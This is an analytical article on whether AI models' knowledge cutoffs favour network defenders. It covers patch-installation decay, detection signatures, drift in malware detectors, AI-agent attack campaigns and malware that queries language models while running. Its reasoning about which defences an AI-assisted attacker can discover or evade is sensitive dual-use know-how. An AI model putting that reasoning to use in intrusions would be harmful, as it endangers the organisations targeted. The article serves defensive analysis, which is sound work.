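# AI models' knowledge cutoffs and defenders who update after training

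## What a knowledge cutoff is, and why it might favour defenders

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which an AI model's training data contains little or nothing. Every large language model has one, including the models that write software, operate computers and sometimes help people break into them. What a model learns in training about the world's computer systems reflects how they were around that date. Defenders continue to install fixes, write new rules for detecting intruders and change how they respond to break-ins. They may therefore gain an advantage as the model ages, but this depends on several separate claims, some of which are much more certain than others.

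### Weights and context

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model pieces of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many adjustments, the weights hold a compressed record of much of what people have written, including software manuals and security notices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer fixes the weights, testers examine the fixed model, and the public gets that same model. A model whose weights no longer change once it is in use is called a frozen model. It does not learn from conversations with users.

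The Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it does not know about software libraries released in March, and it will repeat the same mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. Fixing either problem requires training a new version.

A frozen model can still use information from after its cutoff if that information is in its context, which is the text available to it while it works. This includes the user's request, any documents, tool results and the model's own notes. Context affects the model's output without changing its weights. Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, and placing them in the context. A model with a January cutoff can then answer a question about March by reading a page written in March. Web search is now a common feature, and Anthropic and Google both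 offer it with their current models. The context of a leading model holds about a million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one), enough for several long books.

A model loses what it learns from its context when the conversation ends. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. Developers can reduce the problem by letting the model keep notes between sessions, but this doesn't change its weights.

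Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, put the matter formally. They treat a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state, which may include weights, earlier exchanges and stored memories. Divide z into the weights, θ, and everything else, c. In a frozen model θ is the same on every day of its working life, so news of anything defenders have done since the cutoff can reach the output only through c or x. (Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves keep the word "frozen" for a system in which c stays fixed too. The looser sense, frozen weights and a changing context, is the one that fits the models people actually use.)

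### How old a model's knowledge is

Months pass between a model's cutoff and its release, because the developer has to finish training and test the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record its arrival on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*, from the model directory LLM Reference, dates its introduction to 3 September. The cutoff for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is secondhand. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, gives a cutoff of 18 May 2026 and a release date of 17 November, the same day OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026, and its *Model cards* index dates the card to 2 September.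 Where a developer names only a month, the ages below are counted from the last day of that month.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Age of knowledge at release | Age a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | about 4 months | about 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months | about 16 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |
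| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 (date of card) | about 5 months | about 17 months |

So a model's knowledge is four to six months out of date when it is released, and close to a year and a half out of date if people still use it a year later.

These dates are less exact than they look. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash may reach only to January 2025, which would make it 19 months old at release. A defender who does not know which domains those are cannot tell whether the model's knowledge of a particular firewall dates from this spring or from the year before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists both a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a "training data" cutoff. Both are January 2026 for that model, but they can differ because people go on writing about any given month for years, so the last months before a cutoff tend to be thinly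 covered. A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* came out on 1 September with a June 2026 cutoff, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later with the same one.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the defenders can be set out like this:

1. A model's weights hold nothing about what happened after its cutoff.
2. Defenders change their systems and their habits after that date.
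3. Whether an attack succeeds depends on knowing about those changes.
4. An attacker relying on the model cannot learn about them in time.

If all four hold, the attacker falls behind, and falls further behind each month until a newer model arrives.

Researchers can test the first premise by asking a model, with its tools switched off, about events month by month and seeing when its accuracy falls. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says models "may not be aware" of what happened after their cutoffs. Given the Gemini card, accuracy should fall more gradually than suddenly, and at different dates for different subjects. Still, the premise is about as safe as any in this field.

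Evidence for the second comes from dated records, such as release notes, the revision histories of detection signatures (written rules that flag a known file, pattern or sequence of actions as hostile), and counts of how many machines have a given fix by a given day. We need to measure whether defenders change the parts of a system that an attack touches, not just whether they make changes. If a hospital installs forty updates but leaves one old remote-access server unchanged, those updates won't hinder an intruder who uses that server.

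The third premise is much less secure. Attacks often rely on software flaws, and how knowledge of a flaw goes out of date depends on the type of flaw. A one-day vulnerability, also called an n-day, is publicly known but not yet fixed on every system. A model may know one well if it became public before the cutoff, but that knowledge loses value as owners install the fix. The model's weights do not contain vulnerabilities that became public later. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix, so there is no fix for the attacker to be unaware of. A model that can find such a flaw by examining the software depends little on the flaws it remembers from training. Many intrusions need no software flaw. A stolen password, for example, works until somebody changes it, whatever the model's cutoff.

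An obvious way to test premise 3 is to give one model, offline, two sets of attack tasks, one built on flaws from before its cutoff and one on flaws from after. If the model scores lower on the later set, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or the later tasks may be harder. Testing a second model of similar ability, with a cutoff after both sets, helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the first model solves 60% of the earlier tasks and 40% of the later ones. If the second model's score also drops from 60% to 40%, difficulty explains the fall. If its score holds steady, the first model's missing knowledge is the more likely cause. Records of real intrusions can provide separate evidence by showing how many depended on anything newer than the cutoff of the model involved.

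Testing premise 4 requires comparing the same model with and without retrieval on the same targets, and comparing timelines of real attacks with the dates when defenders announced their changes. An attacker who learns of a fix the day after its release, when most machines still lack it, has learned of it "in time".

### Published, observable and silent changes

Whether an attacker can learn of a change depends mostly on how the change shows itself, so premise 4 has no single answer.

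A published change is one that somebody describes in public. For example, the maker of an office router might release a fix with a notice that lists the faulty versions. Anyone with web access, including a frozen model, can read the notice and learn that routers still running those versions are vulnerable. For published changes, premise 4 holds only if the attacker is offline, does not look for them, or looks too late.

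An observable change is unannounced but obvious to anyone who encounters it. For example, a firm starts asking its staff for a code from their phones as well as a password. An intruder with a stolen password could not have found this out by searching beforehand and learns of it only at the login page, so the premise holds only until then. The defender gains a failed attempt, which may have wasted the attacker's time or drawn attention.

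A silent change is neither announced nor visible. For example, the security team at the same firm writes a private rule that alerts them whenever someone opens the payroll records at three in the morning, but the records still open as usual. Premise 4 holds almost without qualification for silent changes, and retrieval does not weaken it.

Silent changes such as the payroll rule, in one sense the defenders' best case, favour defenders because they are secret, which has very little to do with the cutoff. A model that finished training yesterday would not know the rule either, and neither would a human attacker. Because of its cutoff, a model lacks what a fresher model would have learned in training, but almost all of that has been published and can be retrieved. This weakens the argument from the cutoff, since retrieval can fill most of the gaps the cutoff creates, and the gaps that are hardest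 to fill have another cause.

The argument still has some force even when a model can look things up. A page in the context may be less useful to the model than having trained on a thousand examples. The model also has to identify its knowledge as possibly out of date before it looks anything up.

### The last-mover advantage

The argument gives defenders what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage, the benefit of acting after the other side can no longer change. The essay, which is about systems that keep learning after release, holds that safety measures have had this advantage so far. Testers examine a model whose weights are fixed, so their findings still describe it a month after release. Developers who remove dangerous material from the training data can expect the model to go without most of it because, in the essay's view, a model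 can take in and combine only a limited amount of new material through its context.

Learning after release would end this. A model that built up months of memories on the job would no longer be the model its testers saw, and it could learn in use what its developers had kept out of its training. The essay says the danger is far worse if the updates are unbounded and unreadable, as changes to weights usually are, than if they are limited and stored as text that people can inspect. It says AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release the unbounded, unreadable kind to the general public, but it predicts openly available versions once the technique is widespread. In a January 2026 article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models and was "pretty far" off by the standards of AI.

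The idea applies only partly to computer security. A safety tester acts last because the model under test cannot respond, but a network's defender acts last only relative to the model's weights, which were fixed in training. The attacker chooses when to attack and faces the system as it is that day, so an attacker who can search the web or inspect the system from inside acts last. How far this reverses the advantage depends on how much a model can do with information it has only just read. The essay quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks it hopeless to expect a language model to hold entire new fields of knowledge only in its context. That may well be right about new sciences, but a security notice is only a page or two long, so the objection may not apply to it.

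### A person with a model, and a model on its own

A knowledge cutoff affects a person who uses a model to attack quite differently from a model that attacks by itself, but discussions of "the AI attacker" often don't distinguish between the two.

A person can change models. Suppose someone always used Anthropic's newest Fable model from June 2026 onwards. When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with a January cutoff, its knowledge was about four months old. By the end of August it was seven months old. The next day Fable 5.1 brought that down to two months, and in early December, with Fable 5.2, it was five. The age of the model's knowledge rises and falls for this person but never gets very large, whereas an operation that had stayed with Fable 5 would by December be working with knowledge ten months old. A person can also read the news, or train a model further on recent material, a service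 Google Cloud sells for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases or user-run training as continual learning, because somebody has to decide on them and carry them out. That distinction is sensible for people who test models, but a human attacker can switch models or train one further.

A human attacker cannot always switch to a newer model. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for defensive security work, only to organisations it has verified, and Google Cloud limits the security version of Gemini 4 Neon to customers approved for defensive use. The cutoff that matters is therefore that of the best model the attacker can get, which may be an older one, or one with downloadable weights that nobody can withdraw.

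A model acting on its own keeps the same weights throughout an operation. It can learn of changes made after its training only through its context, which depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions and runs its loop of actions. If the harness has no web access, all four premises apply almost fully to published changes. An offline test of a single model measures this case. A real intrusion directed by a person also depends on which models that person could get and what they had read recently.

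## Patched vulnerabilities: how fast a model's stock of known flaws loses value

A frozen model's knowledge of a published flaw loses value as owners install the fix. Security companies count the machines still missing the fix each week, so flaws are the part of a model's knowledge whose aging is easiest to measure.

### From discovery to the last machine

Someone finds a flaw, proves that it is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers check the report, then write, test and release a fix, called a patch. The release usually comes with an advisory, a public notice that names the faulty versions. The flaw usually also gets an entry in the CVE list, the public register that gives each known flaw a number. Finders commonly wait 90 days before publishing the details, so that the patch can come out first. Finally, whoever runs the software has to install the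 patch on every machine that needs it.

Releasing a patch and installing it can each take months. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how AI has changed the finding and fixing of flaws, looked at 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser came faster, taking 36 to 45 days in 2026 for outside reports. Once released, a patch for office computer software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, according to earlier research that Lbath and colleagues cite. In another study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

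"Microsoft has patched it" means only that a patch exists. If the maker of an office router releases a fix on 1 March, nearly every router of that type is still vulnerable on 2 March, except those that update themselves or have very prompt owners. Even automatic updates can be slow. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them, compared with 41 days for updates that people installed by hand.

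A model can learn about a flaw in training only if someone wrote about it before the cutoff, and by then a patch was usually out. So by the day the model is released, the patch has normally been available for at least the four to six months since the cutoff, and probably for much longer if the flaw is well covered in the training data.

### How long installation takes

The best recent figures concern flaws that attackers are known to use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of these flaws, which had 1,526 entries in February 2026 and which security teams use to decide what to fix first. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, used scanning records from more than 13,000 organisations to measure how many of the catalogued flaws in their systems had been fixed by the end of 2025. The organisations had fixed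 26% of them on every affected machine, 58% on some machines and 16% on none. The fully fixed share had been 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

A count at the end of the year can make patching look slower than it is, because defenders have had little time to fix flaws that entered the catalogue in December. A survival curve avoids this by tracking each case from the day CISA listed the flaw. Verizon's curve uses records from the security company Qualys, which cover more than 10,000 organisations from 2022 to 2025, with one record for each flaw on each machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the underlying numbers. Of 527 million cases in the 2025 data, 68% were still open after a week, 35% after four weeks, 21% after three months, 13% after six months and 9%, or about 47 million, after a year. Patching had nearly stopped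 by then, with the open share falling by only 0.7 percentage points over the final twelve weeks of the year.

Qualys has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells patching tools and concludes that companies need more automation, though Verizon published the same percentages. The sample contains only machines that are scanned, so it probably misses servers that organisations have lost track of. Organisations also had less than a year to fix flaws that CISA listed late in the period, which makes the far end of the curve less certain.

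Individual flaws also differ widely from the average. Organisations took 137 days on average to fix a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, and about 15% of vulnerable systems still had it a year after disclosure. They took 459 days to fix one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between business programs. A model's knowledge of the ActiveMQ flaw would therefore stay useful several times longer than the curve suggests.

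Flaws outside CISA's catalogue get less attention and probably stay open longer. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that organisations take 159 days to fix half of all their open flaws, based on data from more than 500 organisations. The data come from Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019), so the figure is less useful as a current estimate than as a reminder that flaws in CISA's catalogue are fixed faster than most.

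### A simple decay model

Two numbers are enough for a rough description. Let f be the share of vulnerable machines that never get the patch. Let h be the half-life, the time in which half of the remaining machines that will get it do get it. The share still open t days after the patch comes out is then

S(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

For example, if f = 10% and h = 30 days, 55% of the machines are still vulnerable after 30 days. This is the 10% that will stay vulnerable permanently plus half of the other 90%. After 60 days, the share falls to 32.5%. After 300 days, or ten half-lives, the second term has shrunk to 0.9/1024, less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the total is 10.1%, nearly all of it f.

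The formula can be checked against Qualys's curve:

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2024 data | Still open, 2025 data | Formula with f = 10%, h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 68% | 87% |
| 28 | 27% | 35% | 57% |
| 91 | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| 182 | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| 364 | 5% | 9% | 10% |

The formula greatly underestimates how fast owners patch at the start. This is partly because it starts counting at a different time from the data, since owners had already fixed 12% of the 2025 cases before CISA listed the flaw. The main reason is that no single half-life fits. If f is 9%, the 2025 figures imply a half-life of about 18 days between the first week and the fourth, and about 54 days over the next two months. Laptops that update automatically are patched early, leaving machines such as hospital servers that nobody may restart and computers that belong to no department.

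The fit to the 2025 data is quite good from three months onwards, which is the period that matters here, given how old a model's knowledge already is at release. By then, most of the machines that will ever get the patch have it, and the value of the flaws an attacker remembers depends mainly on f.

### Twenty flaws are not twenty separate chances

A stock of old flaws can be useful to an attacker even when each flaw has probably been closed. Suppose a model's stock includes 20 flaws of this age, and the target has a separate machine running the affected software for each one. Each flaw has a 90% chance of being closed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 20 are closed is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the attacker has about an 88% chance of finding at least one open and getting in.

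In practice, whether one flaw gets patched is not independent of whether others do, because the same people maintain the machines. A team that installs one patch on time tends to install the next, a single update often closes several flaws, and a forgotten server misses every patch. In the extreme case, 10% of targets install no patches and the other 90% install all of them. Each flaw is then still open on 10% of targets, but the chance of finding a way into a target stays at 10% no matter how many known flaws the model can try.

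A case between these two is more realistic. Suppose nine targets in ten leave 2% of flaws open and the tenth leaves 82% open, so the average is again 10%. The attacker finds an opening at about a third of the careful targets and practically all of the careless ones, or roughly 40% of all targets. All three cases would produce the same survival curve, so a defender cannot tell from the curve alone how likely a break-in is.

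The chance rises when an organisation has many copies of a program. If it has fifty, and each has a 10% chance of being unpatched, at least one is almost certainly unpatched. This is how organisations can patch nine in ten vulnerable copies within a year and still fully fix only 26% of the flaws they find. But the target may not run the software, the unpatched machine may be unreachable from outside, or other protections may make the flaw useless. When Qualys tested flaws rated as highly exploitable, only a fraction remained a real risk once such protections were counted. The 88% is best read as a warning that many small chances can add up, not as an estimate for any actual company.

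### The flood of 2026

All of these installation figures end in 2025, before AI began finding flaws in very large numbers in 2026. Microsoft issued fixes for nearly 1,000 flaws in September 2026, about ten times its normal monthly number, and for more than 1,400 on 13 October. Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the October batch alone was larger than the total for 2020, Microsoft's previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Attackers were known to be using only one of the flaws when the fixes came out.

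Vulnerability reports also rose across the industry. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the age of the code was known, bugs that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical turned up 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Few records name the tool used to find the bug, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to AI.

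Software makers that search their own code have shipped many times more patches than before, and Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder. Volunteers who maintain free software have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed that ledger in early September for the security firm VulnCheck. By then, Anthropic had 26,153 findings. It had reported 2,096 that were not yet confirmed as fixed, and 202 were marked as fixed.

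Most of the gap between findings and fixes arises before maintainers hear of a flaw, because people have to review each finding first, which Anthropic calls the limiting step. Some findings will also turn out not to be real vulnerabilities. The number of fixes is uncertain by a factor of about two, because Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 where the ledger had 202, a mismatch Garrity noticed. By Lbath and colleagues' count, maintainers had by November fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic had sent directly. Bulk reports also had a low fix rate before language models. Of the reports from an older automated tool that tests the Linux kernel, 26% were fixed within 90 days.

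Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that are disclosed. According to VulnCheck figures in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, by the middle of 2026. The rate for all flaws was about the same. In the first half of the year, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication. That number held steady while the total number of flaws rose.

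### Does faster discovery age a model sooner?

The number of published flaws missing from a model's training data now grows more than twice as fast as it did in 2025. By the end of October 2026, a model whose training data stopped at the end of 2025 was missing 89,749 records. A model with a cutoff one year earlier was missing fewer than half as many at the end of October 2025.

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, not a large share of the known flaws, so new discoveries do not make the old flaws less useful. The model's stock loses value only when owners patch the flaws in it. Faster discovery can indirectly help with that. Windows updates are cumulative, so a machine that installs October's update to fix October's flaws also receives older fixes it had missed. Where updates install automatically, a large number of new patches may well lead to some of the old flaws being fixed too.

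Where people have to approve and schedule each patch, the flood could do the opposite by lengthening the queue. Something like this happened in 2025. Cases in Qualys's data grew by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at nine days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), and organisations closed more cases than ever. Yet the share still open after a year, which is f in the formula, rose from 5% to 9%. For an attacker with 20 independent flaws, that rise alone increases the chance that at least one still works from about 65% to about 85%.

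2026 won't necessarily be worse again. Qualys's load consists of flaws that attackers are known to use, and early exploitation has not grown along with the CVE list. A team that fixes those flaws first and lets most of the 1,400 wait would face a load not much heavier than before, while a team that works through every patch in order of arrival could fall far behind. Most likely, the gap between organisations will widen, with old knowledge becoming outdated sooner at those that update automatically and lasting longer at those that don't.

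Thousands of recorded flaws have been reported or are waiting for review but have not been fixed, so they remain open on every machine that runs the affected software. A model working from memory cannot use them, because their details are still private and were not in any training data.

### What patching does to an attacker working from memory

An attacker who will accept any victim loses little, because nine per cent of a very large number is still a large number, and attackers still use old flaws every day. Verizon looked at 991 catalogued flaws that had seen some attack activity over twelve months. Nearly half were under attack almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and 80% of those had entered the CVE list before 2024. Every model in the table of cutoffs above could have learned about these older flaws in training. A 2026 cutoff is therefore no obstacle to this kind of attacker,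 and a 2024 cutoff would be only a small one.

An attacker's success against a particular organisation depends on how well that organisation maintains its machines. The table applies the formula, with a half-life of 30 days, to 20 independent flaws, first 120 days and then 300 days after their patches came out. A model's newest knowledge is roughly 120 days old on its release day and 300 days old six months later.

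| Share never patched (f) | Chance that at least one of 20 is open, after 120 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 88% |
| 1% | 78% | 20% |
| 0% | 72% | 2% |

Six months of ageing cuts the attacker's chance of success from 72% to 2% at the well-kept target, but barely changes it at the badly kept one. Defenders get the full benefit only if they patch every machine. In the middle row, leaving one machine in a hundred unpatched raises the final figure tenfold.

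Some organisations come close to patching all their known flaws. Abbasi describes a minority that patch likely targets before CISA lists them, and they account for most of the 63.7 million cases closed ahead of listing in 2025. Even at their best, organisations fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection, and three years of extra spending have barely raised that figure. This delay is a serious weakness against an attacker who reads advisories as they appear, but it matters very little against a model whose training data covers only flaws from months ago, because a careful organisation will have patched those long before the model goes on sale.

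So premise 2 holds for a well-maintained target, where patching makes a model's remembered flaws nearly worthless within a year of its cutoff. The attacker then needs a flaw newer than the model's training, a flaw nobody has found yet, or a way in that involves no flaw. Breaches that start without a flaw are common. In Verizon's data, exploiting flaws was the most frequent way into an organisation, but it began only 31% of breaches. Phishing began 16%, and stolen or misused credentials began 13%.

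## Detection signatures: what changes after the cutoff and what stays the same

An attacker who has broken into a network still has to stay unnoticed long enough to do something useful there. Defenders look for intruders with detection signatures and add new ones every day. A frozen model's weights contain none of the signatures added after its training cutoff. Knowing about them would often not help an attacker, though, because many miss freshly written code anyway, and others flag an action even when the attacker knows about them.

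### Three levels of detection

The crudest way to recognise a hostile program, such as one that steals passwords saved in a web browser, is an exact match. Antivirus software computes the file's hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the file, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known hostile files. Defenders keep similar lists of internet addresses that attackers have used. Exact matches rarely cause false alarms, but changing one byte gives the file a new hash, so the lists go out of date quickly and security companies add to them continuously. Much of this information is public. For example, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, publishes a weekly list of the hostile files it has seen most often. Old knowledge hurts an attacker here only if they reuse a file or address that defenders have since listed.

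A pattern rule matches a distinctive fragment, such as an odd line of text that the password thief's author left in every version. Defenders usually write rules for files in a language called YARA, and many use a system called Snort for rules about network traffic. One pattern rule can cover hundreds of versions of a program, so it stays useful for longer than a hash. New rules appear whenever somebody analyses new malware or a new flaw, sometimes as soon as the patch is released. According to Cisco (2025), Talos published a Snort rule against attacks on a Microsoft SharePoint flaw as part of its coverage of the 8 July 2025 patches. Many of these rules are public, while others go only to paying customers. An attacker with old knowledge typically makes the mistake of reusing published attack code without knowing that a rule now covers it.

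A behaviour rule describes what a program or user does, whatever the code looks like. In the example, the rule looks for a program other than the browser that opens the browser's password file and then sends data to an outside server. A password stealer has to do something like this. Behaviour rules change the most slowly, because the actions that intrusions require change slowly, and much of the work on them is preventing false alarms from backup tools and other legitimate software. Security companies describe these rules in outline but tend to keep the exact conditions secret, so an attacker usually learns of a rule only when it blocks something, if at all. An attacker with old knowledge may assume a sequence of actions looks ordinary when defenders have been watching for it for months.

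Security products combine all of these. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fake recipe app that turned up at more than 50 organisations. The app carried a valid digital signature, so the first check of the file raised no alarm. Behaviour analysis then found two oddities, and the final verdict came from running the app in a sandbox (an isolated computer on which defenders run a suspicious file and watch it). The company's software blocked the app wherever it was set up to do so.

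### When a new signature catches an old attacker

Exact matches fail against new code, whatever its author knows. Unit 42 found seven builds of a ransomware program called FunkSec on its customers' machines, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025. Several research groups think the author used a language model to write part of it. Each build has its own hash, so a list containing the first would not have matched the second. But the builds behaved like other ransomware, so Unit 42's sandbox classed all seven as malware, and its software raised an alert for every build that ran. The author's knowledge of defenders' lists, old or new, would not have prevented this detection.

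Address lists have the same weakness. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to attract attackers, had been tracking one hostile address since early July 2026. On 31 August an attacker used that address to prepare a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker then compromised at least 440 installations with the help of hundreds of AI agents. The agents launched the main campaign on 1 September through a second server, so blocking the first address in July would probably not have been enough. GreyNoise published the addresses, file hashes and commands it had seen, but warned that the list was incomplete because the attacker kept changing things during the campaign.

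A behaviour rule flags an action whether or not the attacker has read about the rule. Knowing about it helps only if the attacker can reach the same end in another way that no rule covers. There may be few other ways to read a stolen password file, but there are many ways to move a document out of a company, so knowing the rule could help an attacker more in the second case.

Outdated knowledge therefore matters most when a published method became detectable by a new rule after the cutoff and the model still uses the method by default. Suppose a researcher describes a method in November 2025, a model's training data ends in January 2026, and security companies release a detection rule in March. In October the model may still treat the method as a good choice, while a model with a June cutoff might have learned of the rule and chosen differently. If the older model uses such methods in 30%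 of its attempts, and half of its targets have the rules, the rules flag 15% of its attempts. A newer model could avoid at most that 15%, and less if it tends to use the same methods.

An attacker's model probably would have known many of the signatures that defenders use. GreyNoise found that the toolkit in the PaperCut campaign consisted of publicly available tools, many of them familiar to defenders for years, though the attacker did not use every one. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns run with AI agents in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, and also found standard tools and distinct traces of the agents' activity. Defenders' rules for the best-known of these tools are older than any current model, and a great deal of public writing about them also predates the cutoffs. If attackers still use such tools, they aren't getting caught because they don't know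 recent signatures. They may expect that many targets have weak detection or nobody reading the alerts, which would have been a reasonable bet in the PaperCut campaign.

### Learned detectors have a cutoff too

Many security products also use learned detectors, which are classifiers trained on examples of hostile and ordinary activity. A learned detector can flag a file nobody has seen before if the file resembles hostile files from the training set. But the detector is also a frozen model between updates, so it has a cutoff too.

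As malware changes, a detector becomes less accurate at recognizing it. Researchers call this concept drift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) gives the usual definition, a change over time in the relation between the input data and what is being predicted, in this case whether a file is malicious. Ordinary software changes too, so an old detector can also raise false alarms about harmless new programs.

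Measuring drift requires files with reliable dates. Researchers train the detector on earlier files and test it on later ones. If they shuffle the files first, the detector trains on some files that are newer than the ones it is tested on, an advantage it would never have in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists this and test sets with an unrealistic share of hostile files as the two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues, had already shown that such biases inflated the scores of Android malware detectors. Its figures describe the software of the 2010s and are out of date, but researchers still use its rules for a fair test.

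*AsmRAG* (2026) followed this design with more recent files. The researchers sorted their test files by the date on which someone first saw them, from June 2023 to December 2024, and divided them into four groups of equal size. The earliest group was closest to the cutoff of the detectors' own material. They then scored three detectors on each group: EMBER, which works from measured features of a file, ResNeXt+, which treats the file as an image, and their own AsmRAG, which looks up known programs whose code does similar things. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of hostile files the detector flags):

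F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | June–Sept 2023 | Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | Feb–May 2024 | June–Dec 2024 | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| ResNeXt+ | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| AsmRAG | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.960 |

The last column applies a measure from Pendlebury and colleagues called area under time, as *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection under drift, defines it. For scores P₁ to P_N in N successive periods,

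AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

The metric averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For EMBER, the three pairs give 0.942, 0.929 and 0.9135, and their mean is 0.928. A single figure makes detectors easier to compare, but it doesn't show that EMBER's score had dropped to 0.905 by the end.

EMBER's F1 score fell by four points in about a year. If precision and recall are equal, both equal F1, so EMBER would miss 52 of every 1,000 hostile files in the first period and 95 in the last. Known flaws disappear faster, since owners fix them on about nine machines in ten over the same time. AsmRAG declined less than EMBER, which the AsmRAG paper attributes to new versions of a program keeping their hostile logic even when surface features change. Behaviour rules last longer than hashes for the same reason. The comparison comes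 from the AsmRAG paper itself, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the decline, which all three detectors share.

Drift occurs even within malware families that a detector was trained on. *AndroTruth* (2025), a study of Android malware, trained two classifiers on files from before 2020, 2021 or 2022 and tested them on later files from the same families. Both did substantially worse than when the researchers split the files into training and test sets at random.

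All of this harms the defender. A company that last updated its detector in early 2025 and faces a model with a June 2026 cutoff has older knowledge than the model. The company can retrain its detector at any time, while an attacker can't retrain a closed model's weights, but retraining requires new examples and someone to determine which are hostile. Researchers are looking for ways to tell when retraining is worth the effort. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) trains a classifier on one period, tests it on the next, and examines whether changes in the rules it learns can warn of a drop in accuracy. Other methods withhold a verdict when the detector is unsure.

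The advantage in detection therefore goes to whoever updated last. The attacker's frozen model does help the detector in one respect, because a model whose weights don't change should go on writing fairly similar code unless its user asks for something different. Detectors aimed at one particular model are based on this idea.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware authors changed their files to escape exact matches long before language models existed. Some of them have since written malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs and uses the replies. In principle, such a program could differ on every machine and every day.

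In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first two malware programs the group had found that use a language model while running. One version of PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the whole program every hour, but it was unfinished. Its author had switched off the self-update function, and the program could not compromise a victim's machine. The Russian state-backed group APT28 deployed the other program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It relied on a model for the commands that gathered documents and information about the computer, but it did not rewrite itself.

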